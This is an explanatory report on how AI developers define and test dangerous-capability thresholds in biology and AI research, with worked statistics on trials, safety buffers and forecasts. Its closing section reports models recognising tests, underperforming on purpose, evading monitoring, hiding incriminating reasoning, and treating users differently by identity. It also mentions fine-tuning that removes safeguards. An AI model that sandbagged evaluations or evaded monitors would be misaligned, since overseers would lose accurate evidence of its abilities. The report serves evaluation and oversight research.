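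Google has one level for acceleration and one for automation. A model reaches the acceleration level once Google has used it to speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates. Google can confirm this only after the fact, and it has no number to check against. The automation level requires a model to fully automate the work of "any team of researchers at Google" that is improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. Anthropic would act while its models were still five times as expensive as people. "Any team" most naturally means every team, but it could also mean a single team, which a model might replace years earlier.

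### Outcomes and test scores

Meta and xAI have written thresholds in other forms. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, as published in 2025, started from catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them. A model reached the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out such a scenario. The word "uniquely" made this threshold hard to meet, because a model that made an attack much easier would not reach the critical level if the attacker could carry it out some other way.

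xAI used test scores in its framework of August 2025. One criterion for release was that a model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted requests. Anyone with the test and the model can check this, and there is little to interpret. But the score measures how often the model refuses, so a very dangerous model with well-trained refusals would pass. It also depends on which requests xAI includes. A company that uses a score as its threshold still has to make the judgments found in the other companies' wording, but it makes them earlier, when it designs the test.

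### Risk thresholds

With enough information, a developer could work backward from a risk threshold to a capability threshold. Take an illustration with invented figures. Two groups a year attempt a biological attack, and each has a 0.5% chance of success. The yearly risk is then about 1%:

2 × 0.5% = 1%

If society tolerates a yearly risk of 2%, each attempt can have at most a 1% chance of success:

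2% ÷ 2 = 1%

The capability threshold is therefore the point at which a model raises an attacker's chance of success from 0.5% to 1%. This result depends heavily on the number of attempts, which nobody knows.

| Attempts per year | Highest tolerable chance of success | Increase allowed from 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | Fourfold |
| 2 | 1% | Twofold |
| 4 | 0.5% | None |
| 8 | 0.25% | Risk already too high |

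If there are actually four attempts a year instead of two, there is no room for any help from the model. The model may also increase the number of attempts, since more people may try once success looks more likely. If the starting chance of success were 0.1% instead of 0.5%, the limit would still be 1% with two attempts a year, but a model could increase an attacker's chances tenfold before reaching it.

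Even with the right inputs, a developer could hardly test for the threshold directly. A trial would need more than 4,000 people in each group to distinguish a 0.5% success rate from a 1% rate by the usual statistical standards. The developer would have to use a stand-in, as Larch did, and estimate how performance on it relates to a real attack.

The case for risk thresholds is that they limit what people care about and take safeguards into account. Suppose that filters block the model's help in nine attempts out of ten, leaving those attackers with their original 0.5% chance. The model could then raise the remaining attacker's chance to 5.5% before the average across all ten reached 1%. A capability threshold alone would apply equally to this model and to a copy without filters. A legislature or regulator could also set a tolerated level of risk without knowing much about AI.

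The main argument for capability thresholds is that developers can test whether a model has reached them before releasing it. These thresholds also depend less on assumptions about the outside world, which a developer could choose to suit itself. If a threshold were based on estimated risk, a company that wanted to release a model could halve the estimate by assuming one attempted attack a year instead of two, and no test of the model would disprove that assumption.

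Companies already use parts of a risk threshold, though usually not an explicit limit. Google refers to "additional expected harm", which combines probability with severity, and OpenAI estimates both for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It would probably be better to use risk and capability thresholds together, with a public body setting the tolerable risk and developers deriving testable capability thresholds from it. The estimates would still be rough, but developers would have to publish assumptions such as two attempted attacks a year, which outsiders could challenge more easily than the word "significantly".

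## How developers test whether a model has reached a threshold

Developers can't stage a real attack, so they test whether a model has the abilities an attack would require, or run harmless versions of parts of one. They then use the results to argue whether the model meets the threshold as worded. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), automated tests are quick but often give incomplete evidence, while tests that involve experts or volunteers take longer and give better evidence about real harm.

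A developer can sometimes stop after the quick tests. If a new model consistently scores lower in biology than one the developer has already judged safe to release, the developer can reasonably infer that the new model is safe too. But a frontier model usually scores higher than its predecessors, so its developer has to find out what the extra ability would let people do.

### Automated benchmarks

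A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or short problems with known answers. A program gives them to the model and counts the correct responses. In the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, each question lists several statements, and the model must identify exactly which are true. Random guessing would succeed once in 16 tries (2⁴) with four statements and about once in 1,000 (2¹⁰) with ten.

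Human scores on the same questions make a model's score easier to interpret. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result in which the best model outscored 94% of expert virologists, even in the experts' own specialties.

A low score may be misleading, because a model that refuses to answer can get the same zero as one that doesn't know the answer, so testers prefer versions that don't refuse. OpenAI supplied a version of its flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, without biological safeguards for SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside assessment of biological risks. Developers also try to remove questions that the model may have memorized in training.

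With these precautions, a low score is fairly good evidence that a model lacks the knowledge an attacker would want. A high score shows that the model has that knowledge, but a novice would still have to ask for it and then do the work by hand.

### Expert red-teaming

In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get the model to produce something dangerous, or a harmless equivalent. Unlike an automated grader, they can follow up on a vague answer and judge whether a whole plan would work. Other experts may then grade the results.

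Anthropic ran an exercise of this kind on Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, to test whether the model had reached the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. That threshold concerns models that can replace world-leading specialists. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the results from the system card, the developer's report on its tests of a new model. In a scenario involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. In another involving rare earths, 14 of 16 said so. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5.

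However, no submission has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. The exercise suggests that experts work much faster with the model but the resulting plans would probably fail. The time savings are only estimates, because measuring them would require a comparison group. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. thezvi agrees, but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what score would have changed its mind.

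### Agent tasks

In an agent task, the model works alone with a goal and software tools, and a program or an expert scores what it produces. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic used AI research tasks such as speeding up low-level programs, training a language model and writing a compiler. A good set of tasks takes a lot of work to build, but developers can reuse it for each new model.

Agent tasks are particularly relevant to thresholds that involve no human attacker, such as the automated-laboratory part of OpenAI's Critical level in biology. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that Sequitur Research, an outside assessor, tested how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own. In the simulation, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-tier check of its initial findings.

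Unlike short questions, these tasks can show whether a model can keep a long piece of work on course. They work best when the result is easy to score, such as a faster program. Judging whether a model chose a worthwhile research question is harder. A simulated laboratory also contains only the problems its designers thought to include, and a real one has others, such as contaminated samples.

### Controlled trials with people

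A controlled trial measures uplift directly by comparing people who have the model with people who have only the internet. Two research teams published large biology trials in February 2026. Both used models from 2025 but got very different results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests).

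The participants worked on five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, so they had to find a method themselves and choose materials from an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones. Assessors did not know which group a participant was in.

The prespecified main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

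Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a gap that could be due to chance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 80% and 63%, a gap that is less likely to be due to chance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The pooled estimate is weaker evidence than the main result because they planned that analysis only after the trial.

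The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave participants wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. People in the model group came to see the models as less helpful as the weeks went on.

Zhang and colleagues found much more uplift in work done on a computer. They gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), raising accuracy from about 5% to about 17%. One benchmark showed no uplift. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

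The study's design was weaker than the laboratory trial's. Ten of the participants alternated between working with and without models in a fixed order, and a few found some of the questions posted online. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so some of the measured uplift probably came from people passing on a model's answer, which makes the study closer to a benchmark than its design suggests.

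The results most likely differ because a test on a screen ends with the correct answer, while a laboratory trial also requires participants to carry it out. The laboratory trial is therefore better evidence about thresholds for making a weapon, but very few participants finished, so its main result is imprecise. That result is also out of date, because by July 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored higher on three of four knowledge benchmarks than any model SecureBio had previously tested, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

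Developers can't easily solve this by running a new laboratory trial for each model. Hong and colleagues published their trial six months after finishing it in August 2025, whereas Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between June and November 2026. Smaller trials are easier to arrange, and some earlier ones had only eight to ten participants, but trials that small can detect only very large effects.

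### Ruling out and ruling in

A developer rules a threshold in or out when it has good evidence that the model has or lacks the relevant ability. Ruling a threshold out can take less work. In biology, for example, if experts believe that novices fail mainly because they lack hands-on skill, and the model can't help with that, the developer can rule out the threshold even if the model knows a great deal of biology. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a bottleneck assessment, and it depends on the experts being right about where novices get stuck. To rule a threshold in, the developer has to show that the model helps with enough of the process for people to succeed, which usually requires a trial or a realistic simulation.

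Even a long series of failures rules out less than it may seem to.

**Illustration (invented figures): no success in 60 tries.** A developer gives a model the same task 60 times, and the model fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the probability of this happening is (1 − p)⁶⁰. At 95% confidence, the developer can reject any rate that makes the probability less than 5%:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.049

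The model could therefore still succeed about 5% of the time. At that rate, a user who tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of at least one success. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 failures in a row, and ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000. A developer can run that many tries on a benchmark question, but not on a task that takes an expert a day to grade. The calculation also assumes that the developer elicited the model's best performance on every try. If not, the true rate could be higher than calculated.

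Trials with people have a similar problem, because the groups are usually small.

**Illustration (invented figures): a trial with 50 people in each group.** Ten people succeed without the model and 20 succeed with it. The success rates are 20% and 40%, so the uplift is 20 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much this figure would vary by chance from one trial to another, is:

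√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 50 + 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.089, or about 9 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about 2 to 38 points. Because the interval does not include zero, the developer can rule in some uplift. But if its threshold is an uplift of 10 points, the developer can rule the threshold neither in nor out, because the true figure could be on either side of it, even though twice as many people succeeded with the model as without it. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would be about 11 to 29 points, and the developer could rule the threshold in.

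The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues has the same limitation. Its interval for the ratio of success rates includes both 1 (no effect) and 2 (models double the chance of success). A developer whose threshold is a doubling could not use the main result to rule out that a model had reached it.

When a developer can't tell whether a model has reached a threshold, the outcome depends on how the developer responds to that uncertainty. In 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology while acknowledging that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic likewise applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous uplift (*System card*, 2025). This caution seems right when an error could be catastrophic, but it means a company's determination may reveal little about what the model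 can do.

### When models outgrow the tests

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. It then no longer distinguishes between those models. It also cannot show that a model is below a threshold, because that requires a test the model fails. Developers can write harder tests, but models soon improve on those too.

In early 2026, Anthropic's AI research threshold was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. To show that a model had not reached it, Anthropic needed tasks that a junior researcher could do and the model could not, but Claude Opus 4.6 did too well on the tasks Anthropic had. One task was to make a program run faster, and Anthropic had set the cutoff at a 100-fold speedup. According to *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the model reached 427-fold with an experimental setup. Anthropic associated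 a 300-fold speedup with about 40 hours of expert work.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become saturated, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had determined Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but conceded that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and subjective.

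A staff survey is reasonable evidence, since people who work with a model every day are a better guide than a benchmark to how it compares with a junior colleague. But the staff work for the company that would face the burden of crossing the threshold, and 16 people is a small sample. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all thought the model fell short, about 17% of all staff could still disagree, by the same calculation used for the 60 failed tries.

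Anthropic also made the result of its determination matter less. When it launched Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable model, written to the standard it required for models over the threshold. Its report on Opus 4.6 put the risk at "very low but not negligible". Anthropic therefore did much of the work required for a model over the threshold, while maintaining that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. Two weeks later it adopted version 3.0 of its policy, which puts less weight on yes-or-no determinations and more on overall assessments of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of a later system card.

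Anthropic's determinations for later models remained negative, but it became less certain about biology. In June 2026, it judged in the system card that Mythos 5 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 in September, with "some uncertainty". It was more confident about AI research, stating in July that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers.

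By then a model could cross the AI research threshold by replacing researchers or doubling the rate of progress. Mythos 5.2 probably cannot replace researchers. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that METR was one of three outside groups that tested the model before release. METR thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research at Anthropic, but was uncertain. Saturation affected these tests too, since the model nearly reached the top score on a long task of which earlier models had solved half to three quarters.

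The evidence on acceleration was much closer to the threshold. Anthropic said it believed that using Mythos 5.2 internally had not doubled its rate of progress. thezvi rejects this conclusion, citing an estimate that progress was 1.88 times as fast, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. In 32 of 100 repeated fits, the estimate was 2 or more. METR had also estimated a speedup of about 1.9 times, possibly up to 3, although for a more advanced internal model. Because the 95% interval includes 2, it doesn't establish whether the threshold was crossed. If Anthropic had treated this uncertainty as it treated the uncertainty about Opus 4 in biology, it would have counted the threshold as crossed.

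The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, and nine months after the difficult judgment on Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that it had in fact met its AI research threshold. The report came in an update to its S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. Because the threshold also covers expected acceleration, Anthropic based its determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It did not find that any particular model had the ability. In the S-1, Anthropic also warned that it may not identify a significant acceleration until after it has happened.

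### How OpenAI assessed GPT-6.2

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes separate sets of biology tests for the High and Critical thresholds, and further biology assessments for information only. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI concluded that both models met the High threshold in biology and chemistry. It did not place either model at Critical.

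Many of OpenAI's tests cover parts of scientific work, and the system card does not show how many novices could make a weapon with the models' help. According to the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), OpenAI tested that life-sciences model, which it had assessed a few weeks earlier, with questions about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting and with predictions about proteins and viruses.

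Two exploratory tests of GPT-6.2 are meant to measure how well it does research. In Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. According to OpenAI, as quoted by Turner, the test uses 21 results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. The model is therefore unlikely to have seen the answers in training, but 21 results are too few to detect small improvements. In EUREKA-Bench, the model invents and implements a method for a prediction task in computational biology. OpenAI scores the method's accuracy and novelty separately, because a model that can invent methods might open up dangerous lines of research that nobody anticipated.

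Astra's results varied across tests. On OpenAI's own tests, it did slightly worse than earlier models at the High level and made a small net gain at the Critical level. Sequitur Research found large improvements when it tested the model in its simulated laboratory. SecureBio tested the model for less than three weeks and found mixed changes but no distinct jump in ability. Two leading experts thought the model was weak overall at coming up with threats. thezvi suspects that Astra recognized some of the tests and held back, which would make the weaker results unreliable.

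This disagreement hardly affects the High rating, since OpenAI had already treated GPT-5.6 as High in July and small changes in score would not reverse that. It matters more for the Critical threshold, because Sequitur Research's test is the closest to what that threshold describes. OpenAI has started preparing for models that cross the Critical threshold and is developing four scenarios for a more detailed analysis.

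For AI self-improvement, OpenAI determined that Astra met the High threshold and Sol did not. Astra was the first model it had released publicly at that level. In July, none of the models in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had reached it. OpenAI used five tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | What OpenAI scores |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Read the code and logs of a failed OpenAI experiment | Whether it identifies the cause |
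| KernelGen 1P | Write a small program for a calculation on an OpenAI chip | Whether it is faster than a reference version with the same output |
| NanoGPT | Train a small language model from scratch | Time taken to reach a set level of accuracy |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Train an existing model further, with limited time and computation | Improvement on a given task |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Build a machine-learning model from competition data | Accuracy on unseen examples, ranked against reference solutions |

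OpenAI uses Internal Research Debugging and KernelGen in an initial stage of assessment and the other tests in a secondary stage. thezvi singles out a very large jump on NanoGPT as a sign that a model can quickly go from being little help on such work to being very useful.

The standard for OpenAI's High level is a very capable mid-career engineer. Such an engineer would do many of the tasks in the table, but would also have to understand vague requests and notice when an experiment was not worth running. None of the five tests directly measures these last two skills. thezvi doubts that the tests alone give a good picture but considers them sufficient together with OpenAI's experience using the model internally.

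The different results for Astra and Sol also depend on which tests OpenAI considers most important. The two models scored very close to each other on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, but differed substantially on several other tests.

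## Capabilities that tests miss or that appear later

A capability evaluation measures what a model does with particular prompts, tools and instructions, and with limited computation. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats the result as a lower bound. Someone with better software around the model, a larger budget or a better sense of the model's strengths may get more out of it than the developer did. But a developer that clears a model for release needs an upper bound, because it is claiming that the model can't do something.

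### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between the abilities a model shows in a test and those somebody else could bring out of it. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI abilities, cites a 2024 METR result that, on some agentic tasks, this gap can be larger than the difference between one model and the next.

The wording of a question can affect a test's results. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether 17 text models would disclose that they were AI. The phrasing of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in their responses, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. These percentages don't carry over to tests of dangerous capabilities, because this was a test of honesty, but a developer that tests for a dangerous capability with only one phrasing could be similarly misled.

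Further training can make models much more capable without a larger training run. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5% to 25% in roughly the first ten months of 2025. Over the same period, the best score on FrontierMath, whose problems take experts hours or days, rose from about 10% to 25%. Developers achieved most of these gains by training models to reason better. The scores come from new models, so they don't measure how much more users got out of an unchanged model.

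Users can also apply more computation to an existing model, for example by having it try a task many times, but the extra tries only help a user who can recognize a successful one. A program can often check software in seconds, while checking a laboratory protocol may take weeks.

People can also run many copies of a model together, with some planning the work, some doing it and others looking for mistakes. A score for a single copy is a poor guide to what such a group can do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes more broadly that benchmarks may leave out the tools, permissions and combinations of components that determine what a system does in practice. Some developers try to cover these cases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one framework in which the developer promises to use fine-tuning, groups of agents and whatever tools improve performance most.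 The paper rated the developer 75% on whether its elicitation would match that of likely attackers, partly because the framework did not specify how much computation would go into fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning matters most when outsiders have the weights, because they can use it to remove the model's safeguards. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) estimated how much dangerous ability safeguards were holding back in two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. It multiplied how often each model answered dangerous questions by its score on harmless questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Removing the safeguards raised the result more for larger models.

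A made-up example shows why this might happen. Suppose a small model scores 40% on the harmless questions and a large one 80%, and that both answer 5% of dangerous questions with safeguards and 95% without. Removing the safeguards raises the small model's score on the dangerous questions from 2% to 38%, and the large model's from 4% to 76%. Equally effective safeguards therefore hold back twice as much ability in the large model. But two model families are too few to establish a general pattern, and the models tested had fairly basic safeguards.

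A developer can also test for the wrong version of an ability. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's first Risk Report in May and objected that the report's argument left out how much AI might speed up research before fully automating it. Six months later, Anthropic found that it had met its AI research threshold, based on that kind of speedup.

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concludes that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful ability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that gaps in testing create uncertainty but do not prove that a model has a hidden ability.

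### Abilities that rise suddenly

In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A few months later, according to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 13 points higher. The broader Epoch Capabilities Index shows a much less dramatic change, from 150 for Opus 4.5 to 162.5 for Fable 5, which is a little less than a year's progress at the recent rate.

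A benchmark can jump like this if its problems are all about equally hard, since a model that can solve one of them can probably solve most of the others. Long tasks can have the same effect. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the model has to get every step right, and its chance of doing so is the same at each step:

| Success rate per step | Success rate for the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
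| 97% | 54% |
| 99% | 82% |

A developer that scored only the whole task would see almost no ability in a model that gets each step right 80% of the time, and might conclude that the threshold was far away. Scoring each step would give an earlier warning, but the developer has to know what the steps are. Real models can notice and correct some of their mistakes, so they may succeed at the whole task sooner than this calculation suggests.

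### Anthropic's 2024 self-review

Developers can allow for missed abilities and later improvements by setting a safety buffer, a margin between the test result at which they act and the threshold itself. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set a buffer of 6× in effective compute, so a model that passes the tests should still be below the threshold after a sixfold increase. Effective compute accounts for both larger training runs and better methods. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines an increase in it as the extra computation a developer would have needed to match the newer model using the older methods.

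In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and acknowledged several shortcomings. It had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the 6× buffer. It also lacked techniques to predict with confidence how a model would improve with scale, so it had relied on rough predictions and past observations.

Some of Anthropic's tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering, and best-of-N, in which the tester takes several answers and keeps the best. Anthropic had also replaced the sample tasks in its autonomy test without updating the policy, whose ambiguous wording might have required an update. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late.

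Anthropic said that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. An employee who had worked on the policy wrote more precisely, in the discussion under the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, that there had been significant under-elicitation, but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to make them cross. Weak tests did little harm in 2024 because of that distance, but by 2026 Anthropic's models had closed most of it.

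The 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. Anthropic lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had made teams put frequent testing ahead of better testing. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* describes this change as a weakening of the policy. Trading frequency for quality was probably reasonable while models were far from the thresholds, but a long interval becomes riskier as they get closer.

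A broader judgment replaced the 6× buffer. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in widely available techniques for improving it. If Anthropic could not show this, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Staff also informally forecast how much the model's results would improve before the next full round of tests. Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that later improvements were very difficult to estimate.

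Anthropic's current policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), relies mainly on regular reporting and requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those whose risks it has already analyzed. If it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. These extra requirements can keep up with fast progress better than a fixed interval can, but Anthropic decides what counts as significant.

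### How long a safety buffer lasts

The time a buffer lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows by a factor of g each year, a buffer of size b lasts:

12 × ln(b) ÷ ln(g) months

Here ln is the natural logarithm. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold, and at double the rate of progress it grows 81-fold. A 6× buffer would then last:

12 × ln(6) ÷ ln(9) ≈ 9.8 months

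12 × ln(6) ÷ ln(81) ≈ 4.9 months

| | Growth of 9× a year | Growth of 81× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in three months | 1.7× | 3× |
| Increase in six months | 3× | 9× |
| Time to a fourfold increase | 7.6 months | 3.8 months |
| Time to use up a 6× buffer | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

A developer that tests every six months uses only half of the buffer's factor of six between tests at the normal rate. At double that rate, the buffer runs out about a month before the next test. Testing every three months would be frequent enough at either rate.

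Weak elicitation uses up part of the buffer before the interval between tests begins. If a test misses ability equivalent to a twofold increase in effective compute, only a 3× buffer remains. That would last six months at the normal rate and three months at double the rate, when even quarterly tests would leave no margin.

Anthropic's rule of testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute should help, because at double the rate it would require a test after 3.8 months instead of six. But Anthropic planned to measure effective compute during pretraining, the main training run. Because it had no good measure for improvements from later training, better prompts and better tools, it used a calendar interval for those. Much of the progress Bengio and colleagues describe came from later training, so the six-month limit had to cover some of the most important improvements.

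METR estimated in November 2026 that benchmark scores at Anthropic had already been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. If the earlier rate was equivalent to a 9× yearly increase in effective compute, a 6× buffer would now last just over five months, or between 3.5 and 6.5 months across the interval. The conversion is rough because 9× is only Anthropic's example and benchmark points may not correspond neatly to effective compute. METR was also confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the speedup, so a regulator that only counted training operations could have missed it.

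The lead also passes between competing developers much more often than every six months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the median model to top the Epoch index since early 2024 held the lead for about seven weeks.

### How well forecasts have done

A developer could set a buffer with more confidence if it could predict how fast capabilities would improve. Progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index has sometimes looked easy to predict. Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen roughly linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The rate for non-reasoning models was six points a year.

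The change in rate was much harder to predict than the trends before and after it. A forecaster who assumed a gain of six points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 130 in June 2024 would have expected about 142 by June 2026, but Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 that month.

Scores rose above even the steeper line later in 2026. At 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025, the trend would reach about 165 in early September 2026 and 168 in early November. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 169. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 174, about five and a half months ahead of the trend. Epoch's uncertainty intervals for leading models earlier in the year extend about three points either way, so Astra's lead over the trend could be partly measurement error, but Fable's is harder to explain that way.

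METR has had to revise another trend, the growth in models' "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete half the time. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR first estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. For models released in 2024 and 2025, the doubling time was about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. A developer that relied on the older rate would have expected time horizons after one year to be about a third as long as the newer rate implies.

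Experts also underestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. Greenblatt's range is entirely below METR's interval for the rise in benchmark scores, and its top equals the bottom of METR's wider range for the overall acceleration, 1.3 to 3 times.

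Outsiders get this wrong partly because they see only released models. Anthropic had estimated a speedup of 1.7 times in an earlier system card, and METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Outsiders can't easily check METR's estimate, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

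Some forecasts have overestimated capabilities. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark trends greatly overstate what models can do in real research. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks in OpenAI's own work that its models could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than METR's trend implied. Naam used little data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures. METR also warned that its index may overstate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

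Forecasts can be too low for benchmarks and too high for messier work at the same time. Developers can use a forecast of the general trend to decide how often to test, but it is a weak basis for assuming that a particular ability will stay below a threshold, as the sudden rise in FrontierMath scores shows.

### When models recognize a test

All these estimates assume that a model performs normally in tests. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study in which the research program MATS and the evaluation group Apollo Research tested models on 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. In the study, leading models of 2025 could tell tests from real use nearly as well as people could, but they overestimated how likely they were to be in a test.

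A model that recognizes a test could deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Even thousands of failed attempts would be poor evidence of inability if the model was holding back.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring in tests, the model could underperform without being caught. Astra was also less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. These tests do not show that Astra tends to underperform, and in OpenAI's other tests it was less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions.

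A model's behavior can also change depending on who the user appears to be. In August 2026, the non-profit laboratory Transluce published a study in which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities: 70 well-known people in AI, 70 invented people with the same employers, 70 celebrities from other fields and 70 ordinary Americans. The tasks were unrelated to the user. Claude had to predict its own behavior in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade answers and respond to borderline requests.

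Claude was less confident with well-known AI people than with ordinary Americans. On average, its confidence that it would act as it had said was 1.4 percentage points lower, and its confidence that it could solve the problems was 1.5 points lower. It also graded answers 0.11 points lower out of ten. These differences are small but very unlikely to be due to chance, and the effects were much larger for some individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, its confidence in its own behavior fell by 5 points. It was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious and gave substantive help 8.1 points more often. Only 23 of the 280 identities were well-known AI safety researchers, but they accounted for eight of the ten largest overall effects.

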